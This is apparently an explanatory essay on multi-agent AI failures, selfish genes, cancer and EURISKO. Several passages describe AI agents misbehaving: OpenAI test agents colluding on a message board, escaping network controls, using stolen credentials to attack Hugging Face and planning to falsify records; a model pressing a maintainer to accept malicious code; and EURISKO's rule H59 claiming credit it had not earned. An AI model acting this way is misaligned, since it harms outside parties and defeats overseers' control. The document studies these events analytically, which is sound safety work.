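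The budget test supports this. Adding a leader improved the Claude teams at every size, and teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when their leader was told to rank jobs by value. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, by contrast, naming one agent chief executive made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* attributes this to the executive's lack of authority, such as the power to cancel work. But some leaders in the budget test could only give advice, and they helped too. Perhaps knowing what to prioritize matters more than having the power to enforce it, at least among agents willing to take advice.

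Newer models in the game-building experiment mostly avoided clashes by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still got most of its changes accepted. Agents can keep apart in a game with many files, but not when they share a single budget or appointment book. Paliskara and colleagues warn that there may be no leader when different people's agents meet by chance.

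## OpenAI's test agents and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Unlike the Claude agents that fought over one program, a much larger group of agents did harm in July 2026 by working together. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into software, and it meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Their cooperation was collusion because nobody responsible for the agents wanted it.

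Two accounts of the attack came out on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI without payment, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they wrote. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. It made mistakes that took them some time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

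### From a request for help to an attack

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. ExploitGym's developers did not intend this, but it is hard to check whether a task is possible. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

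The agents downloaded software through a shared internal service. On 8 July an agent noticed that others were using the service too, and that it could leave short notes there. It had decided that its task was impossible, so it left a note asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One newcomer wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" The agent that had posted first did not realise that it had started the exchange, and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

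By 13 July the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They set up mailboxes and used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid spoiling one another's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. A second agent with the same task as the first, but a much larger budget, took over its notes and began assigning work to other agents. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

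The agents also got past the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and early the next morning it read data on the company's servers. Another agent did the same and posted it to the board. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in, and the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

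Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. In the meantime, a later set of agents had found the board and copied the first group's way of signing messages.

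### A false belief about the scorer

The agents could probably have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Within hours of the board's first message, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer (the program that marks the answers) would read a transcript of everything they had done and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the calculated flag.

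Press coverage described a false belief that spread among the agents. Wijk and colleagues confirm that the belief was false and that agents passed it on. The first agent, for instance, told its successor that the scorer was strict about how an agent got its flag. But agents could also have picked up the mistake from the paper. Copies of one model that read the same document may well misread their situation in the same way without persuading one another.

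The agents used the board to correct some false beliefs. When their simulated computers began restarting unexpectedly, the agents suspected a shortage of memory, then dropped the idea as counterexamples came in. One agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and others soon pointed out that the prediction was wrong. The belief about the scorer was much harder to test, because an agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer and could not tell the others its score. Some agents left small programs behind to report on the scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found that these revealed little.

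The belief gave the agents a reason to study the scorer and to falsify their own records. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
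| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| Reset the program under test | 25 |
| Help peers or the group | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records. Nobody had time to check these classifications closely. OpenAI's report instead describes the motive as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. The two accounts overlap, since a record of another run could reveal both an answer and how the scorer had treated it. Wijk and colleagues' account seems more likely for most of the agents, because many were already convinced that their task had no proper solution to steal.

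### How separate agents became a group

The impossible tasks are the best-documented cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Persistence also mattered. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. This doesn't show that training had rewarded persistence for its own sake, but OpenAI did document that training had rewarded going out of bounds. In one training task, an agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time, although the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and received the reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs used to produce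 the research model that did most of the attacking.

The agents had also built message boards before. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed an unavailable protein database left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. By late June, agents were using a board to share commands and stolen credentials. OpenAI replaced the affected service on 6 July, which erased the messages, but agents were communicating through the new one two days later. In the training run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

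It is less certain why the habit arose. OpenAI trains its models to delegate parts of a task to subagents and to exchange information with them through an official tool. It believes that the models carried this habit over to settings where they had no such tool. Anderson writes that OpenAI also thinks the training made agents defer to one another. Wijk and colleagues heard a similar suggestion from a researcher, but their investigation's agreed scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour. The deference is well documented, since agents often accepted work from unfamiliar agents on the board, but the claim that training caused it is an inference.

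OpenAI's training can't be the whole explanation if other companies' agents do the same. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anderson's summary, during a security test the model pressed the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies in separate runs also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson considers this less serious than the OpenAI case. He suspects that Anthropic trains its models to delegate in a similar way, which would make the two cases less independent than they look.

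Agents also pointed to their peers' behaviour to justify their own. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It's hard to tell whether agents joined because of such reasoning or used it to excuse a decision they would have made anyway. Most joined soon after one agent had shown that the attack worked, so they may have been influenced more by the method's promise than by the number of peers using it.

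Some agents gave up their own chances, which the prospect of success doesn't explain. An agent that cared only about its own task would have left risky experiments to others and used the results, much as Bill keeps his cap and hopes for Rose's. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of this. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail, and others tried to recruit agents that had little budget left or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent that had promised to take part tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it to "please honor commit", and the first gave in, reasoning that the expected benefit to the group justified the sacrifice.

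### Doubts that rarely changed anything

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that decided to stay out because the activity was malicious. Another would not restart or delete Hugging Face's computers but kept using stolen credentials.

The group sometimes restrained its members. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access, using an account it had found on a computer the agents had broken into. A second agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. The second agent had earlier found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the servers, so its scruples evidently didn't extend to the attack itself.

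No agent told a human what was going on. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. One thought that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and others saw nobody they could tell. An obvious way to report problems might have helped in those few cases, but most agents never looked for one.

### Unintended, but not without warning

No one at OpenAI appears to have wanted the attack. OpenAI calls it an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. The agents chose to break into Hugging Face, often knowing that they shouldn't. But they did so to learn about the scorer, and as far as the transcripts show, none of them aimed to damage the company. The harm was therefore unintended in the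 same sense as the trading program's manipulation of a benchmark.

The attack could probably have been foreseen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

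On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the service offline. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI made several fixes before restarting tests on 7 July. OpenAI's report says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand that there was a message board or why it mattered. But some people at OpenAI knew that agents were breaking out and talking to one another, and the company had switched off safeguards to measure what its models could do. Both facts bear on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, even if perhaps nobody could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

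### Can safe members form an unsafe group?

Developers mostly test their models one agent at a time, so it matters whether the results carry over to groups. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines this question for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The paper builds on a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action.

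Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for approval from a person who always judges correctly is worth 6, because the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. If the person is wrong with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the agent should wait unless the person is wrong more than 40% of the time. An agent that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to ask them, if it trusts their judgement enough.

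Agrawal and colleagues then imagine two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. The first system's payoff comes first:

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it is corrigible on its own. If the second system acts, the first gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. As in the stag hunt, there are two Nash equilibria, one where both systems wait and one where both act. With these payoffs, each system should act without asking if it thinks the other is less than one-third likely to wait.

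Agrawal and colleagues call a group "incorrigible" if it has even one equilibrium in which some agent prefers not to wait. The two systems therefore count as collectively incorrigible, even though they might both wait every time. The example proves that corrigible agents can form a group that bypasses people, but not how often they will. The example also fits rival countries better than the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents were not racing one another or waiting for anyone's approval.

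Cooperating agents can also behave worse than a single agent. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, found this in 12 simulated business tasks, described in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. In ten tasks, a client asked a consultancy for a profitable plan in a situation based on a real American enforcement case, such as one over discriminatory lending. Either one agent wrote the plan, or a group of agents with roles such as research director and cost specialist worked on it by email. In the other two, agents wrote software to recommend news or decide which hospital patients to treat.

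With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups' plans were better for business but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. On a scale from 1 to 7, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher for following the principles. Single agents refused more often, which explains part of the gap, but 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed every refusal. On a plan to sell more painkillers, for example, the single agent scored 5.16 and the groups 3.42. An AI model scored the plans, but people who rated 74 plans without knowing whether a single agent or a group had written them found the same gap.

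Shen and colleagues think that agents with a narrow part of the work overlooked the ethical limits on the whole task. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Simple review steps did not eliminate the problem. The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and claim only that realistic cases of this kind exist.

A hacking group exploited the same weakness in 2025. According to Anderson, it split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. The hackers intended the harm, but each agent saw too little of the plan to recognise it.

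Refusals protect much less when one willing agent is enough to cause harm. If each agent refuses a harmful step nine times in ten, a lone agent takes it 10% of the time. If twenty agents decide independently and any of them can take the step for the group, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the agents are copies that always choose alike, the chance stays at 10%, but when one takes the step, all twenty do. On OpenAI's board, an agent that found a way in could share it with everyone, so one refusal made little difference.

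Anderson also says the agents that attacked Hugging Face may not have been safe to begin with. They were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may only have given them better means and an excuse. OpenAI's follow-up tests lend this some support. When the company ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. If a drop that large holds up outside OpenAI's own tests, each agent's individual behavior matters a great deal.

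But the group probably gave agents reasons to act as well as the means. A lone agent has no reason to ruin its own task for others' benefit, yet at least one agent agreed to do so after others pressed it, even though it had a very large budget left. Running the same agents on the same tasks, with and without a board, would show how much the group changed their behavior. Wijk and colleagues did not run this comparison, and they could not have run it with the main model because OpenAI had shut it down.

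Evidence of such group failures in deployed systems was also still scarce in February 2026, according to the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts. The attack five months later harmed a real company, but it came from a test with safeguards turned off, and mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI nevertheless responded by pausing part of its training in August.

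## Genes and cells that spread at the body's expense

Selection alone can cause genes and cells to spread in ways that damage the body they are part of. They have no reasons for what they do, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, many of which wrote theirs down. One variant of a mouse chromosome kills every embryo that inherits it from both parents, yet it has probably lasted for more than a million years. Cancer cells can multiply until the body that feeds them dies.

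### How the t haplotype gets around fair inheritance

A mouse has two copies of nearly every chromosome, one from each parent. Each sperm or egg receives only one copy from each pair, and normally both are equally likely to be passed on. A gene variant therefore usually becomes more common only if it helps its carriers leave more young, which benefits the other genes in the same body equally.

The *t* haplotype in mice breaks the rule that a parent passes each chromosome of a pair to half its young. A haplotype is a set of neighbouring gene variants that a parent passes on together, and this one covers about a third of mouse chromosome 17. A carrier has one *t* chromosome and one ordinary one. Female carriers pass *t* to half their young, but males pass it to about 90%. In crosses reported in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, 89.7% of the young of carrier fathers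 and ordinary mothers inherited *t*, compared with 51.8% when only the mother was a carrier.

A male that carries the *t* haplotype makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it. Some genes in the haplotype produce substances that interfere with the tails of all his developing sperm. Another gene produces an antidote late in development, which stays inside the sperm that carry *t*. The other sperm swim badly and rarely reach an egg.

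The poison and the antidote come from different genes, which help the *t* haplotype spread only if they stay together. Paired chromosomes normally swap pieces when sperm and eggs form, and a swap could leave a chromosome with the poison but not the antidote, so that it disabled its own sperm. Several long stretches of the *t* haplotype run backwards compared with the ordinary chromosome, which prevents the swap. But without swapping, selection removes harmful mutations less effectively, and most *t* haplotypes now carry mutations that kill an embryo with two copies of the same version of the haplotype.

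### The model

A simple model, more than 60 years old, predicts how common *t* should become. It assumes that mice mate at random, each female has one mate, and carriers are as healthy as other mice. *H* is the share of adults that are carriers, and *m* is the probability that a carrier male passes on *t*.

- Half of the carrier females' eggs contain *t*, so the share of all eggs with *t* is *H*/2.
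- The share of successful sperm with *t* is *mH*.
- The share of embryos with two copies is therefore *mH*²/2, and these die.
- The share with exactly one copy is *H*/2 + *mH* − *mH*².

Dividing the single-copy embryos by the survivors gives the share of carriers in the next generation. When that share stops changing,

*H* = (*H*/2 + *mH* − *mH*²) / (1 − *mH*²/2).

Dividing both sides by *H* and rearranging gives (1 − *H*)² = (1 − *m*)/*m*, so

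*H* = 1 − √((1 − *m*)/*m*).

If *m* is 0.9, the square root is one third and *H* is two thirds. Each carrier has one *t* chromosome out of two, so the variant's frequency is one third. The share of embryos that die each generation is 0.9 × (2/3)² / 2, or one fifth. With fair inheritance, *m* would be 0.5 and *H* would be zero, because nothing would make up for the deaths.

The deaths do little to stop *t* at first, because carriers seldom mate with each other. While carriers are rare, their share grows by a factor of 1.4 in each generation, 0.5 through mothers plus 0.9 through fathers. If they start at 1% of adults, they pass one half in 17 generations. The population would be better off without *t* at every stage.

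### Why wild mice carry less of it

Far fewer than two thirds of wild mice carry *t*. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) cites surveys that put the variant's frequency between 5% and 15%, so about 10% to 30% of mice are carriers. Biologists have proposed many explanations. Small, isolated groups of mice might lose *t* by chance, although a little migration would bring it back. Carriers might be less healthy, but studies disagree. Female carriers spend more time near the smell of non-carrier males, but nobody has shown that they choose their mates this way.

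Manser and colleagues studied a free-living population that researchers had started with 12 mice in a barn near Zurich in 2002. In about five and a half years, or seven mouse generations, the share of carriers fell from about 48% to 9%, although the simple model predicted a rise. Female carriers lived longer than other females, which made the fall more puzzling.

The researchers suspected polyandry, in which a female mates with more than one male while she is fertile. A carrier male that disables nearly all of his ordinary sperm has only about 56% of the usual number of working sperm. If only sperm numbers mattered, he would fertilise about 36% of the eggs when competing with a non-carrier. In laboratory tests, carriers fertilised only 11%, so the poison apparently harms the *t* sperm too.

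Manser, König and Lindholm (2020), in *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, found more than one father in 47% of 682 litters. Because some matings leave no young, they estimated that the mother had mated with several males in about 61% of litters. Only 11.8% of newborn mice carried the gene drive.

If every female in the model had two mates, a carrier male would take part in twice as many matings but fertilize only 11.3% of the eggs in each, or 22.6% of his former total. If a share *p* of females have two mates, the growth factor for rare carriers becomes 0.5 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.774*p*), which falls below 1 when *p* is greater than about 57%. The researchers' fuller calculation gives a threshold of 58%, with a margin of error from 52% to 74%. Their estimate of *p*, 61%, is above the threshold but within the margin of error, so it is uncertain whether multiple mating alone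 would eliminate *t*.

Double mating probably wasn't the only cause of the fall in the barn. Starting from 48% carriers, with 61% of females having two mates, the changed model gives about 30% carriers after seven generations, rather than the barn's 9%. Some females had three or four mates, which would speed up the fall, and chance matters in a population that small. Carriers were also more likely to emigrate, which lowers their share in the barn without making *t* rarer overall.

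### The parliament of genes

Another possible limit is a gene elsewhere in the body that switches off the harmful one. In his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*, the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genes in a body to a parliament. A variant that spreads by harming the body also harms the other genes, which are much more numerous. A mutation in any of them that silences the variant could spread, because bodies with that mutation leave more young.

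In *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, Scott and West (2019) worked out when selection should favor suppressing variants that spread by distorting some trait of the body, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. Suppose a variant reaches 75% of a carrier's young instead of 50%, but reduces the number of young by 10%. While it is rare, its copies multiply by 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 in each generation. Once it is common, a suppressor that reduces the number of young by 1% will spread, because bodies with the suppressor have 99 young for every 90 that the others have. If the variant reduced the number by only 0.5%, the same suppressor would not spread, and the distortion would remain, but with little effect.

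In the model, selection also makes distorters stronger, since stronger ones reach more offspring. Eventually a distorter does enough harm for a suppressor to spread. Serious distortions should therefore be temporary, as long as suppression reduces the organism's fitness only slightly.

Distortions can last longer if many genes gain from them. For example, every gene on the X chromosome gains from a surplus of daughters. Scott and West, following Leigh, call the genes that gain a "cabal". If the cabal makes up a share *θ* of the genome, and distorters and suppressors arise equally often per gene, the average distortion over time is about *θ*/(1 − *θ*) of its full strength. For the largest real cabal they give, about 4% of the genes in human females, the average distortion is also about 4% of full strength. A cabal of 20% would raise it to a quarter, and a cabal of half the genome would keep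 it close to full strength.

The best evidence comes from fruit flies. In *Drosophila simulans*, a gene on the X chromosome called *Dox* disrupts sperm that carry a Y, so over 80% of a male's offspring are daughters. This skew rarely appears because another gene, *Nmy*, produces small molecules that silence *Dox*. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes *Nmy* as an altered copy of *Dox*. Crosses between fly species sometimes produce skewed sex ratios that neither parent species shows, which suggests that each species had been suppressing genes like *Dox*.

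However, biologists notice a skewed sex ratio much more easily than most other effects, so the known cases may not be typical. There are also exceptions. Presgraves and colleagues point out that another fruit fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, has a sex-ratio distorter with no known suppressor, although there has been plenty of time for one to evolve.

Suppressors of *t* also appear to be absent or very rare in wild mice. Scott and West's model leaves out variants that spread by disabling rival sperm without distorting a trait, so this doesn't contradict it. But the omission limits how reassuring their result is, because dead embryos are a serious harm whether or not they count as a distorted trait. *Ancient gene drives* explains that such variants should either spread to every member of a species or disappear, yet some have persisted for hundreds of thousands of years. Manser and colleagues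 suggest that multiple mating may already have kept *t* too rare for a suppressor to be much use. They found no sign that females had evolved to mate more often in response to *t*, but the barn had so few carriers that the effect would have been hard to detect.

### Cancer and the body's controls

Nearly all the cells of a body descend from one fertilised egg and begin with the same genes. Most will leave no descendants after the body dies, but the sperm or eggs they support carry copies of their genes. A mutation can make one cell divide slightly more often than its neighbours, or die slightly less often, so that its descendants become more common. Some of these descendants acquire further mutations, and selection continues among them.

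Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, describe cancer as cheating in five kinds of cooperation:

| What cells in a healthy body do | What cancer cells do |
|---|---|
| Divide only when the body needs new cells | Keep dividing |
| Destroy themselves when damaged or no longer needed | Survive |
| Specialise, for example as skin or muscle | Fail to specialise, or lose their specialism |
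| Share food and oxygen | Take more, often by making new blood vessels grow towards them |
| Maintain the tissue around them | Break it down, which lets them invade |

Aktipis and colleagues looked for cancer-like growths in animals, plants, fungi and seaweeds, which evolved complex bodies separately. In every group they found cells that had failed to specialise, a feature missing from older lists of the main features of cancer. Some of the evidence is thin, particularly for sea creatures, where a few old reports describe lumps that other biologists later dismissed as harmless.

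Bodies have several overlapping defences against cancer. Most cells in an adult rarely divide. A cell that starts to divide has to pass a series of checks, and one that fails them may stop dividing for good or destroy itself. The immune system removes some abnormal cells, although tumours can also use the inflammation it causes to grow. These controls evolved in much the same way as gene suppressors, because animals that died early of cancer left fewer offspring. Selection acts much more weakly against cancers that appear after an animal has finished reproducing.

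Large animals need better controls on cancer than small ones. If a small animal has a 1% lifetime risk of cancer, an animal with a thousand times as many cells and the same risk per cell would have a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of avoiding it, or less than one in 20,000. Elephants and whales also live much longer than mice, which gives each line of cells more time to become cancerous. But they get far less cancer than expected from their size and lifespan, a puzzle biologists call Peto's paradox.

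In elephants, part of the answer may be a gene called *TP53*, which helps damaged cells destroy themselves. Humans have one such gene, with a copy from each parent, whereas elephants have 20. People with one faulty copy have a lifetime cancer risk of about 90%, according to *Peto's Paradox*. Abegglen and colleagues found in 2015 that elephant white blood cells self-destruct more readily than human ones after radiation damage. *The Role of TP53 in Adaptation and Evolution* summarises that work and reports that mice with extra *TP53* genes resist cancer.

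*TP53 copy number expansion* (2016) reports that elephants' extra genes don't seem to switch other genes on directly, as the original does, but make cells more sensitive to damage. The extra genes multiplied at around the time that elephants' ancestors grew large. The study concludes only that they "may have played a direct role" in that growth, which seems right, because the timing could be a coincidence and whales would need a separate explanation.

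### A cancer that outlives its host

Most cancers die with their host, however well their cells competed inside it. But a cancer of the Tasmanian devil, a meat-eating marsupial about the size of a small dog, outlives its hosts because devils pass living cancer cells to each other by biting. The tumours grow on the face and mouth, and all of them descend from the cells of one female who died long ago. Biologists first saw the disease in north-eastern Tasmania in 1996. It has since spread across most of the island and greatly reduced the number of devils, according to *The Origins and Vulnerabilities of Two Transmissible Cancers in Tasmanian Devils*.

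Transmissible cancers are rare, partly because an animal's immune system normally destroys cells from another animal. *The devil is in the details* (Storfer, Hohenlohe and colleagues, 2018) lists others in dogs and laboratory hamsters. Between people, cancer has spread only in unusual circumstances, such as from an organ donor to a patient taking drugs that suppress the immune system. So it was a surprise when routine screening in 2014 found that Tasmanian devils had a second transmissible cancer, which had started in a male.

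Within one body, selection favours the fastest-growing cancer cells, even if they kill the host within months. A cancer that spreads between animals also has to leave its host alive long enough to infect another, which in Tasmanian devils happens through biting. The devil cancer lives much like a parasite, and *Genome Sequencing and Analysis of the Tasmanian Devil and Its Transmissible Cancer* describes it as having acquired adaptations for moving between hosts.

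### What "selfish" and "cheating" mean

Richard Dawkins made the phrase "selfish gene" famous with his 1976 book of that name. The philosopher Mary Midgley objected that genes can't be selfish, since they have no feelings or motives. Dawkins replied that he had defined the word by how a gene affects its chances of being copied, not by any motive. This answers the charge that he thought genes had intentions. But readers still associate "selfish" with its ordinary meaning, so Midgley had reason to worry about how they would understand it.

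The word "selfish" also has two technical meanings. In Dawkins's sense, every successful gene is selfish, including one that spreads by helping the whole body. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) uses a narrower sense, in which a selfish element increases its own transmission at the expense of other genes in the same body. The *t* haplotype is selfish in both senses, while a gene for good eyesight is selfish only in Dawkins's. *Inteins, introns, and homing endonucleases* avoids the confusion by calling the narrower group "parasitic".

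Aktipis and colleagues define "cheating" by a cell as breaking shared rules in a way that gives the cell an advantage, and say explicitly that they don't mean an evolved strategy. An ordinary tumour starts from scratch in each body and has only that body's lifetime to change. The *t* haplotype has had over a million years, which is why its poison and antidote fit together so well that they look designed.

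A different objection, made in an essay in The New York Review of Books, is that biologists are wrong to treat genes as the real competitors and bodies as "mere vehicles". Animals are what live, mate and die, and a gene's effect depends on the body it is in. For most genes, it makes little difference whether biologists focus on the gene or the body, because whatever helps the body helps the gene. The choice matters a great deal for *t*, because its spread can't be explained by any benefit to mice but can be explained by counting copies of *t*, which takes only a few lines of algebra.

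Biologists can count copies of *t* without imagining it as an agent, but imagining it as one can suggest where to look. Carrier males do badly where females have many mates, so a biologist thinking this way might guess that carriers should move elsewhere. *Selfish migrants* examines how selection could produce this tendency, and *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system* describes tests that found it. *t* can therefore reasonably be called a subagent, meaning a part that acts or spreads by a criterion of its own.

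The same way of thinking can also mislead, because selection can only keep whatever has already left more copies. It does not get rid of the mutations that kill embryos with two copies of *t*, as a planner in charge of *t* would, even though each of those deaths destroys two *t* chromosomes. Nor does it stop a tumour growing before it kills its host, as a planner in charge of the tumour would.

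## EURISKO and Hayek: programs whose parts competed for credit

A program can improve itself by making new rules and keeping only those that help. To do this, it must work out which rules deserve credit when many were involved in a success. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, named this the credit-assignment problem in 1961. If the program assigns credit wrongly, a rule that contributes nothing can spread, much as the *t* haplotype spreads among mice.

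Suppose a chess program plays 100 games and wins 50. One rule ran in 20 of the games, and the program won 18 of those. Another rule does nothing, but runs in every game. If a rule gets a point for each win in which it ran, the useful rule gets 18 points and the idle one gets 50. A program that copied its rules in proportion to their points would fill up with idle ones. Dividing each rule's points by the number of games in which it ran corrects the ranking, giving 0.9 for the useful rule and 0.5 for the idle one. But a rule that ran only once, in a game the program would have won anyway, would score 1, more than the useful rule.

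### The rule that signed other rules' work

Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program for discovering new ideas in any field, which he had begun planning at Stanford in 1976. It used heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it". The rules could create, change and delete other rules. Each rule had a Worth between 0 and 1,000, which rose if the rule led to useful results and fell if it wasted computer time. When two rules were otherwise about equal, EURISKO chose the one with the higher Worth.

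EURISKO is best known for playing Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982, largely by exploiting gaps in those rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number aboard to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on each, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

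One of EURISKO's rules, H59, exploited a similar gap in EURISKO. Its Worth quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited, but couldn't see what made the rule so good. After watching it closely, he found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

EURISKO depended heavily on such records. At first they listed "Lenat" as each concept's creator, but more and more of them came to name the rules that had made the concepts, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*. Lenat's *Starting EURISKO* (1981), a log of an early run, shows that the rules wrote some of these entries themselves. When a rule called H1 proposed a task, its code entered "CreditTo H1" beside the task. The same code set the task's priority, apparently by averaging H1's Worth with that of the concept concerned. For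 a concept worth 500, a rule worth 700 would give its task a priority of 600, and a rule worth 999 would give it about 750. A rule with undeserved credit could therefore raise the priority of its own proposals and get the chance to earn more credit.

EURISKO also made new rules by swapping names inside old ones. In one step of the 1981 run, it replaced "H1" with "H1-2" in code that calculated a new conjecture's worth. Lenat doesn't explain where H59 came from, but an edit of about that size might have been enough to produce it.

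Another rule in the log used the credit records to find and delete concepts that had led to "lots of garbage" and whose Worth had fallen to 175 or less. A rule that put its name on everything would therefore have been blamed for bad results too. H59 avoided this because it put its name only on conjectures with high Worth.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to stop, because the rules could modify all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the program beyond their reach. EURISKO also produced a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. Luckily, that rule was one of the first it deleted, which ended the problem. If EURISKO had deleted the rules in random order, about half of the others would have gone first on average.

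### How far to believe the EURISKO story

Lenat went through the program's results about every twelve hours, removing rules he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the tournament win and EURISKO 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. His involvement makes EURISKO weaker evidence of what a program can discover by itself. His reviews also limited the harm from bad rules, although H59 survived them for a while because its score looked so good.

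Few outsiders saw the program at work, and White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes it and AM as having "grand claims but few eyewitnesses". Lenat kept the code private and later said he had no copy, but White_Flame explains that a programmer found it among his files in a Stanford archive after he died in 2023. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 gives instructions for running the recovered code on a modern version of its original programming system. The recovered code shows that the program was real and lets other people study it, but running it today doesn't prove that it found the winning fleets in the way Lenat described.

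Researchers had already raised doubts about AM, EURISKO's predecessor, which rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers. On Usenet, an early internet forum, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich accepted that AM had behaved in new and interesting ways, but called it a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why. Lenat and Brown took up that question in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. According to Lenat, AM worked by making small changes to short programs in the language Lisp, which is so close to mathematics that many of the changes happened to produce sensible mathematical ideas.

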